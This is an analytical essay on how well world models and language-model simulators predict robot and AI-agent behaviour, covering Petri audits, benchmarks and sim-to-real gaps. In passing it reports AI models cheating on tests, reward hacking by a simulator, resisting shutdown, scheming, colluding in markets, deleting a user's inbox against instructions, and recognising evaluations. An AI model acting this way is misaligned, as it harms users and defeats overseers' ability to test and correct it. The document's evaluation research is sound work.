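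A video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome. If a gripper only just catches the edge of a cup, the cup might rise or slip, and a video of either would look plausible. The training penalises impossible outcomes, but it doesn't teach the model which of two possible outcomes would happen. Li and colleagues also note that the defect detector works only from images, so it may reward an error that something in the scene hides from view.

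### How and when policies fail

Two robots can have the same success rate but pose very different risks if one fails by dropping the cup it was asked to fetch and the other by picking up a knife instead. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce such differences. Their main results use 20 tasks for two-armed robots in a physics simulator called RoboTwin. They ran each of five policies 50 times on each task, for 5,000 reference runs. They then started each world model from the same scenes and let the policies respond to the images it generated.

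Two experts labelled every failure as either a planning failure, where the robot chose the wrong target or order of steps, or an execution failure, where it tried the right step and failed. They noted the stage of the task at which the run went wrong. The researchers also repeated the reference runs in the physics simulator, which shows how much results change by chance, and so how well a perfect world model could do.

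| Measure | Repeat of the reference | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Correlation of policies' failures at each stage | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type (points) | 6.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |

Even the models that ranked policies best were almost useless for comparing where the policies failed. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the generated videos would have worked on placing the block, though the policy failed more often at grasping it.

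Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the world models could predict when a policy stops working. They changed an object's position, angle or size in small steps until the policy's success rate in the physics simulator dropped by at least 30 percentage points from one step to the next, then checked whether the world models showed the same drop. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

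Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers chose these pairs for their large changes, which any imperfect predictor will tend to understate. But when the team repeated the reference runs, the changes were within 2 points of the original on average, while even the best model for each kind of change was off by at least 46 points. A tester who relied on these models would overestimate the range of conditions a policy can handle.

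The 0.60 in the table is far below the correlations in the other studies. Differences between two studies that tested Ctrl-World may help explain why. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between success rates in Ctrl-World and RoboTwin, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.17. Li and colleagues replayed recorded movements, so flawed images couldn't lead the policy into further mistakes. They also pooled results from different tasks, which raises the correlation if a model merely reproduces the differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. The two teams also used different tasks and policies, so I can't say how much each difference contributed. Developers who want to know which policy is best at a particular job need the within-task comparison, which is harder to get right.

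### Long runs and drift

A world model is ordinarily trained to predict the next frames from real ones, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. If it misplaces a cup slightly, that error becomes part of the input for the next frames, which may be a little worse, and the policy reacts to the errors too. If each second of video had a 2% chance of corrupting an object that matters to the task, about 85% of 8-second runs would be free of such errors, but only 55% of 30-second runs and 30% of one-minute runs.

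Ma and colleagues found that general video generators often began with plausible footage but lost track of camera angles and objects within 40 seconds. They also found that some common measures of video quality favour bad simulators. For example, a model that ignores the robot's movements and generates a still picture scores very well on background stability. Across entries to a public competition, background stability correlated at −0.45 with people's judgements of how well the simulated runs matched real ones. A general vision-language model's ratings of the physics of each contact were also a poor guide to those judgements (−0.11). A judge that the team trained on human scores did much better, agreeing exactly with people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

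One way to reduce drift is to train the model on its own imperfect output. RoboWorld does this one step at a time and mixes in real frames, so that the model doesn't learn to connect a movement with the wrong result. PrimeSim trains on whole generated episodes. It also keeps in memory the first image, a few of the older frames and all the most recent ones, so an object that an arm has hidden for a few seconds can reappear in the right place.

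Davies and colleagues measured the effect on runs of 61 to 105 seconds. With training on short clips only, image quality fell by 18.3 decibels from the start of a run to the end, meaning the squared error per pixel grew about 68-fold. With whole-episode training and the layered memory, quality fell by 6 decibels, and the error grew about fourfold. These runs used recorded movements, so they did not test whether the model predicts success rates on long tasks correctly.

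### Training a policy in the simulator that tests it

A developer with a cheap simulator will also want to use it for training. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim, rewarding it whenever a classifier judged the task complete. The policy's success rate in a separate physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so almost all of the improvement it measured also appeared in the physics simulator.

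The researchers deliberately kept this training short, and longer training could make the simulator's results match real trials less closely. Suppose one way of grasping a cup works 70% of the time, and the simulator shows this correctly. Another works 20% of the time, but the simulator shows it working 90% of the time because it fills in the gap between the gripper and the cup. Training in the simulator will favour the second grasp. An error too rare to affect the average before training can then appear in most runs, and the robot will still score very well when tested in the same simulator.

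Picking the version with the highest simulated score out of many has a milder form of the same effect, since the winner's score is likely to be too high. Earlier agreement between the simulator and real trials therefore doesn't show that the simulator's scores are accurate for a policy that a developer has since trained or selected with it. That policy needs a test in a different simulator or, better, on a real robot.

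### Rare scenes on the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a driving world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change the car's actions, for example to see what would have happened if it hadn't given way. They can also rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words. Waymo wants to prepare its driving software for events that its cars rarely or never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement included sample videos but no figures for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones.

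Luo and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between real drives and simulated reconstructions of the same drives. Developers can't make that comparison for a car that meets an elephant, because they have no real drive to reconstruct. They can at least check parts of the scene separately, for example whether the simulated car takes as long to stop on a wet road as a real one does.

Even a perfectly realistic scene doesn't show how often the car will crash in use, because that also depends on how often the situation arises:

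> crashes per mile = dangerous situations per mile × share of those situations that end in a crash

Simulation can estimate how often a car crashes in a given scene, but only records of real traffic can show how often that scene occurs. For example, a car might hit the child in 2% of 1,000 generated scenes in which a child runs out between parked vehicles. If a child runs out like this once in 100,000 miles, the car will have one such crash every 5 million miles. If it happens once in 10 million miles, the car will have one every 500 million.

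The 2% may be wrong too. A text prompt produces children who are typical of the world model's output, and they may be slower or easier to see than real ones. Importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues used, can't correct for this, because an engineer who types a description of a scene doesn't know how probable that scene is in real traffic or in the simulator. Generated scenes are still useful for finding faults and checking that a fix works.

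### What the simulator itself costs

The 6-cent cost of a run doesn't include building the simulator. PrimeSim was trained on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and GigaWorld-1 on more than 12,000 hours of video. Li and colleagues released human labels for 44,900 generated videos. Much of this data was already public, and several teams have released their models, so a new user doesn't have to pay for all of it again. PrimeSim could follow the movements of an unfamiliar robot after 100 to 200 small training steps on recordings of that robot. Producing plausible videos of a new robot therefore takes little extra training, but the user still has to check whether the videos predict the robot's successes and failures.

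Running 1,600 real trials, as Google DeepMind did for its comparison, would take about 64 hours of human work at 2.4 minutes a trial and cost $3,200 at $50 an hour. A hypothetical company that spends $100,000 on adapting a world model and saves $1.94 on each simulated trial would break even after about 52,000 simulated trials. Each new round of 1,600 real trials would raise that number by about 1,650. If the company simulated 4,000 trials a week to test new versions of its policy, it would break even in a little over three months. A laboratory that tests one robot a year would spend less on real trials.

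The company has to repeat at least part of the comparison when it changes the robot, the tasks, the world model or the judge, and when a new policy moves in ways that earlier ones didn't. If it picks these real trials at random from the simulated cases, it can use them both to check the simulator and to correct the simulator's average by the method in the previous section. Badithela and colleagues did this with a physics simulator and needed roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer real trials.

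DreamTrue reports a correlation of 0.80 between individual runs, which would suggest a larger saving. But it used replayed movements, compared them with a physics simulator instead of reality, and pooled four policies and several tasks. The correlation could be much lower for a single policy on a single task.

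## Can language models simulate the software and people an agent deals with?

Most software agents deal mainly with text, such as command output, web pages and customer messages, and a language model can write all of these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call a model that does this a text world model. It can simulate either the software or the person using it. Such simulators are already useful for finding failures worth investigating, but they are a poor way to measure how often an agent will fail in real use.

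### How a deleted file comes back

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the instructions a language model needs to simulate a terminal. They tell the model to act as a terminal, list the commands the agent may send, and give examples of real output. They can also describe the computer's starting state, such as its operating system, installed programs and free disk space, and specify an event, such as the disk filling up halfway through an installation. After each command, the model reads the instructions and the conversation so far, then predicts the terminal's output.

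A real computer stores its files, but a language model simulating one has only the conversation and must work out the current state from it at every step. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a file called report.txt. Suppose an agent deletes this file because it contains customers' addresses, and the simulator correctly prints nothing, as a real terminal would. Thirty commands later, the agent tries to open the file to check that it is gone. A real terminal would report that no such file exists, but the simulator fails to account for the deletion and prints a plausible report full of addresses.

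From then on, the run no longer shows what the agent would do on a real computer. The agent may decide that the deletion failed and try something more drastic, such as erasing the whole folder. A grader would judge the agent reckless, although it would have finished the job safely on a real computer. The simulator also reads its own false output as part of the record, so its later replies are likely to agree with the mistake.

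Even rare errors add up over a long simulation. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted about 99% of single replies correctly in simple text games. At that rate, if errors were independent, 61% of 50-step runs would contain no error, but only 13% of 200-step runs would.

### From ToolEmu to trained simulators

In ToolEmu, an early test of the idea, Ruan and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools an agent called. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be realistic. A false-alarm rate of nearly a third is tolerable if someone confirms each failure on a real system, but the figure doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed.

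The Qwen team trained two models specifically as simulators. They simulate terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. For websites, phones and desktops, they describe the screen in text.

Training had three stages. The models first learned from a large collection of recorded interactions and from texts on subjects such as law and medicine. They then used about 7,000 selected examples to practise reasoning about the effects of an action before writing the reply. In the last stage, a judge model scored their replies, and programs checked some of them. At one point the simulator learned to add remarks about how well an operation had gone, which raised the judge's scores without making the output more accurate. The program checks helped to correct this.

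To measure fidelity, the team took 2,170 steps from real runs and gave each simulator the true history up to each step. GPT-5.2 then compared the simulator's reply with the real one for format, facts, consistency, realism and quality. The larger Qwen simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the Qwen model it was based on. Web search was hardest, with a best score of 37.8, because results depend on web pages that keep changing. The scores are GPT-5.2's ratings, not percentages of correct replies. Since every step began from the true history, they don't measure how far a simulator drifts when it continues from its own mistakes.

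### The right reply and the wrong data

A simulator can also write a correct reply while getting the underlying data wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests the reply and the data separately, using 400 requests to 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. The model receives all the stored data, the agent's request and the code that handles it, and must write the reply and list every change to the data. The researchers run the real code and accept only an exact match.

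When a request changed nothing, all seven models they tested got the data right at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they got it right only 10% to 23% of the time, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. A larger set, with 100 requests for each number of changes, shows how quickly accuracy falls:

| Changes to the data | Gemini 3.1 Pro: reply correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: data correct | All seven models: data correct |
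|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 1–6% |
| 12 | 45% | 8% | 0–10% |

Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. For example, marking a task as completed changes both its status and its completion time, which the real program records to a fraction of a second. No model could predict that time exactly, but a practical simulator could read it from a clock. Liu and colleagues don't separate such errors from the rest.

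Many other errors, however, are plain mistakes. When an agent tried to add three valid wildlife sightings to a database, four models rejected them for invented reasons, such as claiming that a latitude of 38.75 was invalid. When asked to analyse Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2, one of those four models, also analysed Sony's.

When a request made at least three changes and the model got the data wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. In those cases, neither the agent nor someone reading the transcript would notice the error until a later step depended on the data. This is the same problem as with the deleted file, even though here the models were given the full state.

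Specialised training helped a little. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, got the data right on 45.3% of the 400 requests, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven models without reasoning. It still nearly always failed when a request made five or more changes.

If testers know the rules of the environment, they can avoid most of these errors by having a language model write a program that simulates it, instead of writing each reply itself. Li and colleagues describe this as a separate way to build a text world model. When the program runs, a deleted file stays deleted, and simulating each step uses no tokens. The program can contain bugs, but engineers only need to find and fix each one once.

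### Simulators built from recordings

Testers may not have the code or know the rules of a company's internal system, but they may have recordings of people or agents using it. Long and colleagues built a simulator called Trace2Env for this situation. A language model first turns the recordings into a reference work called a worldbook, which lists the possible actions, the data they can change, the rules that seem to hold and examples of real output. The researchers used 20 recorded runs to build the worldbook for a terminal.

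During a test, the simulator uses the worldbook and keeps an explicit record of the current state. For each action the agent takes, the simulator proposes a reply and any changes to the record, and ordinary software checks the changes before saving them. If the agent deletes report.txt, the record should still list it as deleted thirty commands later.

To check whole runs, Long and colleagues used two text games, ALFWorld (set in a household) and SciWorld (set in a science laboratory). An agent attempted each task once in the real game and once in the simulator. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated run in the real game.

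| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Simulated runs that succeed when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, simple prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, simple prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With a simple prompt, the simulated success rate in ALFWorld was only 4 points too high, but almost none of the runs behind it would have worked in the real game. In one, the agent used a command that the game doesn't support, but the simulator reported that the agent had put down a box of tissues, and the run continued. Some video world models also produce accurate average success rates but get individual runs wrong.

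Replaying is a strict test because the agent can't respond to an error message by trying another command, as it could in the real game. But a safety tester who read the simulated transcripts would mostly be studying events that couldn't have happened.

Trace2Env's advantage in ALFWorld is far too large to be chance, but the improvement from 45% to 60% in SciWorld could be chance because there were only 40 tasks. Both games are also much simpler than most real software. When Long and colleagues tested single replies from a terminal, Trace2Env scored 65 out of 100 and a simple prompt scored 56. Recordings also have a weakness for safety testing, because they contain ordinary use and so help least when an agent does something new and dangerous.

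### What Petri invents

Anthropic looks for harmful behaviour in simulated environments using Petri, a free auditing tool it released in October 2025. The company says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A tester writes a short description of a scenario, and an auditor model simulates it. Anthropic says the auditor can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and make up their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

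A simulated workplace can contain clues that it isn't real. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version of any that seem implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios to give more background and make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Together, the two changes produced a median 47% drop in signs that Claude models recognised the test.

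Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. But Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more routine material.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model one Petri transcript and one real coding session and asked it which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript half the time. The judge chose it in only 4.6% of comparisons at first, and in 32.8% once the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and program code.

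In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a test that its code couldn't pass and told not to alter the test. The extra realism did not significantly change how often it cheated. That is mildly reassuring, although the result covers only one kind of behaviour in five coding scenarios.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was unusual. For a story in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never chose the Petri transcript. A more detailed story raised that rate to 15%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge is part of the problem, since it also rated real conversations as less realistic when they involved harmful requests.

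Petri 3.0's Dish add-on runs the tested model with its real system prompt and scaffold, which should remove many of the clues. But EnvSimBench shows that a transcript can look entirely real and still contain a wrong tool result, so these realism checks don't establish that the simulated software behaves correctly.

### Simulated customers

To simulate a customer, testers give a language model a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality. For example, they might tell it to get a flight moved to Tuesday, give it the booking number and tell it to refuse to pay more than 50 dollars. The model then talks to the agent and ends the conversation when the matter appears settled. Its mistakes are harder to spot than a reappearing file, since a real customer could say many different things.

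A simulated customer can make the agent's job too easy by stating the problem clearly, answering every question and never losing patience. At a hypothetical company, 70% of customers behave this way, and the agent helps 80% of them. The other 30% are vague or angry, and the agent helps only 40% of them, so its real success rate is 68%. If every simulated customer is clear and patient, the measured rate will be 80%. Running more conversations will narrow the error bar but won't bring the estimate closer to 68%.

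Developers can train a model to write more like real people. Li and colleagues describe a project that took 384,000 human conversations and swapped the roles so that the model learned to write the person's side. A company would still need its own records to know how many of its customers are vague or angry.

Realistic messages don't guarantee a realistic conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were harder to distinguish from real ones. When Petri's auditor used it, the audits as a whole did not become more realistic, because the course of the conversation and the harmful scenario still made them recognizable as tests.

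In safety tests, simulated users are often more difficult than real ones. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a model pressures the agent in every conversation. In one, the user pushes the agent to close a building permit because a summary lists all inspections as complete. The agent checks the records, which show that the fire inspection is still outstanding, and closes the permit anyway. This failure is useful to know about, but most permit applicants don't apply pressure at every turn.

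### How much a simulator can save

The simulator replaces the environment, but testers still have to pay for the agent. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, used published logs to work out how much evaluation time went on the environment. The share was about 34% for WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, and 41% for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. If the environment takes a share *e* of the time, and the simulator needs *r* times as long as the real environment, then

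> share of time saved = e × (1 − r)

A free, instant simulator has an *r* of 0, so it could save at most 34% on WebArena. One that took half as long as the real websites would save 17%, and one that took twice as long would add 34%. On τ²-bench, the 41% already includes time taken by a language model that plays the customer, so a large part of it may be impossible to save.

A language model can easily be slower than the software it simulates. In the terminal tests, Trace2Env took 38 seconds and cost 19 cents per reply, while a simple prompt took 26 seconds and cost about 4 cents. A real terminal answers most simple commands almost instantly. Over a 50-step run, Trace2Env would add 32 minutes and more than $9, nearly as much as the $10 AISI paid for an average hacking run. Renting a mid-range GPU for 32 minutes at $1.50 an hour would cost 80 cents.

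A simulator could save more when an agent spends hours training a model, as in MLE-bench, because it could write a plausible training result in seconds. But the test is meant to measure whether the agent's model works, and the simulator's result would only be a guess.

The Qwen team says its simulator is "Not for Cost Reduction". Simulators are more valuable where they save engineering work. Jia and colleagues started with 112 scenarios written by experts and used a language model to produce 960 more, with simulated tools. Even at one hour each and $100 an hour, writing the 960 by hand would cost $96,000.

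Simulators also let testers run tests that would be unsafe on a real system, such as giving an agent control of a hospital's records or letting it make irreversible payments. Agents in AISI's cyber test acted against real people, which an agent on a simulated internet can't do. Testers can also ask the simulator for rare conditions, such as a tool that returns only part of the data.

That control can also change the behaviour testers are trying to measure. The Qwen team trained one search agent with a live search engine and another with a simulator that deliberately left the full answer out of its search results. The simulator-trained agent learned to open about 4 full pages per task, while the other opened about 1.5. It also did better on real searches, scoring 50.3% against 45.6%. The artificial conditions were therefore good for training, but they would mislead testers about how often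 an agent opens full pages in ordinary use.

### From candidate failures to failure rates

As with robots, testers can use an imperfect simulator to find possible failures and then try to repeat them with real software. If a simulator flags 50 failures and is about as accurate as ToolEmu, roughly 34 of them will be realistic. Testers then need to build only 50 real test cases instead of a thousand.

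A simulated record that shows no harm is much weaker evidence. If the simulator wrongly rejects a valid command, as models did with the wildlife sightings, the agent may never reach the step where it would have caused harm, and nobody will rebuild the run to check because no harm appeared in it.

Failure rates depend on which scenarios the testers chose. Across 12 agents, Jia and colleagues judged 47.1% of runs unsafe, but they had designed every scenario to tempt the agent into a failure. Anthropic cautions that Petri scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in 18 of Petri 2.0's 181 scenarios, or about 10%. If Anthropic added another 181 that gave the model no chance to misbehave, the rate would fall to about 5% without any change in the model.

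To estimate a real-world rate, testers need to know how often each situation arises in use and how often the simulator gets the outcome wrong. They can measure the simulator's error by running some of the same cases on the real system, then correct the simulated average, as Badithela and colleagues did for robots. They may not be able to do this safely with a hospital's live records or a bank's payment system, and then they can't measure the error.

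## What do tests outside deployment miss?

An exact copy of a hospital's software would still leave out the patients, the staff and the years of notes an agent would have to read. A test result may therefore not hold in deployment, even when the software is simulated without error.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take a way of sorting the reasons from robotics. They define the gap as

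> gap = score in the test − score in the real environment

and trace it to four parts of the loop in which an agent acts. Observations are what the agent reads or sees, and actions are what it can do. Transitions are the ways the environment responds, and rewards are what counts as success. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Part of the loop | In a typical test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A clear request in English | Typing errors, irrelevant documents, other languages |
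| Actions | A few distinct tools | Many overlapping tools, some with misleading names |
| Transitions | Every tool call works | Timeouts, incomplete replies, people who react |
| Rewards | Completing the task | Completing it without undue cost, delay or harm |

### A different mix of users and tasks

Liu and colleagues cite a study of agents that received requests in several languages but had to use tools that expected English. The agents often chose the right tool but entered a value in the user's language, so the call failed. GPT-5 made errors on 13.5% of English requests and 28.5% of Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rates were 5.5% and 46.5%.

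A company that tested only in English would choose the Qwen model over GPT-5. But if 40% of its customers wrote in Chinese, the Qwen model would fail on 21.9% of requests and GPT-5 on 19.5%. Testers can't easily guess how language will affect errors. All five models in the study made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although developers have far less Igbo text to train on.

The kind of task matters at least as much. OpenAI's researchers gave its agents a range of tasks, and the agents completed 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software for running finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At those rates, a team that assigned nine monitoring jobs for every programming job would see a success rate of 74%, while a team that assigned the reverse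 mix would see 30%.

When the mix of requests in a test differs from real use, testers can correct for the difference by weighting each request's success rate by its share of real use, but weighting doesn't help with requests that nobody thought to test.

### Defenders, faults and long histories

Testing an AI agent on an undefended network can overstate the danger it poses, because the agent doesn't have to avoid detection. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If a real company's security staff had an additional 5% chance of stopping the agent at each step, it would get past them through all 32 steps 19% of the time, and its success rate would drop to about 12%.

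Tests that leave out tool faults are more likely to make an agent look too safe than too dangerous. If 2% of tool calls time out, 64% of runs with 50 calls will include at least one timeout. An agent that responds to a timeout by sending a payment again could pass every test in which the tools always work.

Most tests also start with an empty context, while an assistant in daily use builds up a long one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey of 40 benchmarks, cites research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. Scaffolds that replace old text with a summary may also leave out a safety instruction. The survey links this risk to an incident in February 2026, when a user told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting and it raced to delete the user's inbox anyway. None of the 40 benchmarks tests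 whether safety instructions survive such summaries.

The survey recommends testing each agent over at least ten sessions. With 100 tasks, 8 repeats and AISI's average of $10 a run, using ten sessions instead of one would raise the cost from $8,000 to $80,000.

### People and other agents react

People change how they work once they have an agent. By October 2026, each OpenAI researcher's agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At peak times, two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Someone supervising four agents probably checks each one less carefully than a study volunteer who has only one.

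The help available to people who use agents also changes. In September OpenAI reported that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A study conducted in January would have measured people who could still easily ask a colleague, so it wouldn't show how they cope with an agent's mistakes without that help.

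Agents also affect each other. In one of the surveyed benchmarks, SafeAgents, attacks on a set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In another, AgentLeak, testers who read only a group's final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents had leaked the information in messages to one another. ColludeBench simulated markets in which secret coordination between agents eliminated the benefit to buyers, and someone checking only one agent's prices might not have noticed anything wrong.

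All nine benchmarks for groups of agents use isolated environments and a limited set of tools. A company with 20 agents has 190 pairs to consider, before counting larger groups or the agents its suppliers and customers use. Testers usually can't run another company's agents with the real instructions and data those agents use.

Some failures show up only when many people use a system. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, but it would occur ten times a day on average in a product with 10 million daily sessions. Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model to approve invoices, and a fraudster finds wording that fools it. A test of one copy could reveal the weakness, but not how much money the companies would lose before anyone noticed.

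### Do more realistic benchmarks find more harm?

The survey sorts its 40 benchmarks by the realism of the environment, on a scale with five levels.

| Level | What the test uses | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Recorded interactions, with no agent acting | 0 |
| Emulated | Tool results written by a language model | 1 |
| Sandboxed | Real or artificial tools in an isolated environment | 34 |
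| Containerised | Real tools running in software containers | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

One paper concludes that more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour. In its main example, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks in OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark, even when the user's request was harmless. The failure rate in ToolEmu, an emulated benchmark, was 23.9%.

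Comparing these figures can't isolate the effect of realism. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the 50% to 86% covers only the OpenAgentSafety tasks that could lead to harm. The benchmarks also use different tasks, tools and scoring, and they came out about two years apart. Less realistic tests can also produce high rates. In one sandboxed test, Grok 4 resisted being shut down in 97% of trials.

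Making a test more realistic can reduce the harm it measures. In WASP, the only live benchmark, attackers often got an agent to start following their instructions, but the agent was not capable enough to carry them out fully. To measure the effect of realism, researchers would need to give the same agents the same tasks in two environments, one more realistic than the other, and score both the same way.

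#### Whether the benchmarks agree

The survey also tested 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents resist prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. The survey measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. *W* was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the survey found no evidence of agreement.

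This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears. The calculation used only 11 models, because Llama 4 Maverick didn't complete AgentHarm. Ten of the 11 tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that test gives almost no information about their order. On AgentHarm, the five safest models differed by one response out of 50. Using the published scores and the standard correction for ties, I get a *W* of about 0.19, which is still below the average for unrelated rankings.

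I also suspect that the AgentDojo scores are reversed. They show every attack succeeding against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, appears safest on AgentDojo. The survey calculated these scores as 1 minus a "security" score. If that security score already measured successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking.

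Reversing the AgentDojo ranking would raise *W* to about 0.56, and unrelated rankings would agree that closely only about 1% of the time. Models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's settings, as the survey points out, but they would do so just as consistently if the scores were reversed. The original logs could show whether they were. Until someone checks them, the *W* of 0.10 is poor evidence that benchmarks contradict each other.

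The four benchmarks test different hazards, and a model can be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring hidden instructions. So even if the value of 0.10 is correct, it would not show that realism changes rankings.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes good results ambiguous, because the model may be safe or may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

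A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure. It might also suspect this when it works for real users, and if it did so equally often, its suspicion would be less of a reason to distrust the tests. Testers therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

Suppose a model does no harm in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the tester discards 960 of those runs because the model suspected a test, the remaining 40 show only that the rate is probably below about 7%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% again would take about 25,000 runs. At 10 dollars a run, this would raise the cost from 10,000 dollars to 250,000. Even then, the model might have suspected a test in the remaining runs without saying so, or those runs might have been the ones that gave it the least temptation to do harm.

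A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In the more realistic Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as in the less realistic ones, and some models took fewer drastic actions, though some of them had probably just missed the opportunity. A model might also misbehave more in an obviously artificial scenario because it treats it as a story.

Small changes to a test can have large effects unrelated to awareness. The survey describes a study of scheming, in which agents secretly pursue their own goals, where removing one tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Closer oversight sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25%, which is hard to explain if models simply behave better when watched.

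A tester can isolate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by changing only a cue in the scenario, such as a statement that the exercise is a test. The tester would need about 590 runs with the cue and 590 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misbehaviour from 5% to 2%. At 10 dollars a run, this would cost about 12,000 dollars. A clear difference would show that the cue affects behaviour. If there is no difference, the model may have ignored the cue or recognised the test in both versions.

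### Benchmark time horizons and real work

Companies can avoid some of these problems by measuring how agents do on their employees' real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's tests appear to show much greater ability, with time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate.

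METR's curve allows a rough comparison. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent OpenAI's two ranges, the October figures give a time horizon of about 2.2 hours at a 50% success rate and 16 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure differs from METR's by a factor of about twelve, although METR tested public models and OpenAI's researchers also use internal ones.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Naam argues that such gaps show that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them are badly misleading. He puts the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so its match with the rough fit is partly luck. The Google figure comes from data that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

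Naam compares these figures with time horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predicted horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI, or 33 times its figure, and about 6 hours for Google, or 41 times its figure. These predictions are extrapolations, not results from METR's own tests of the models.

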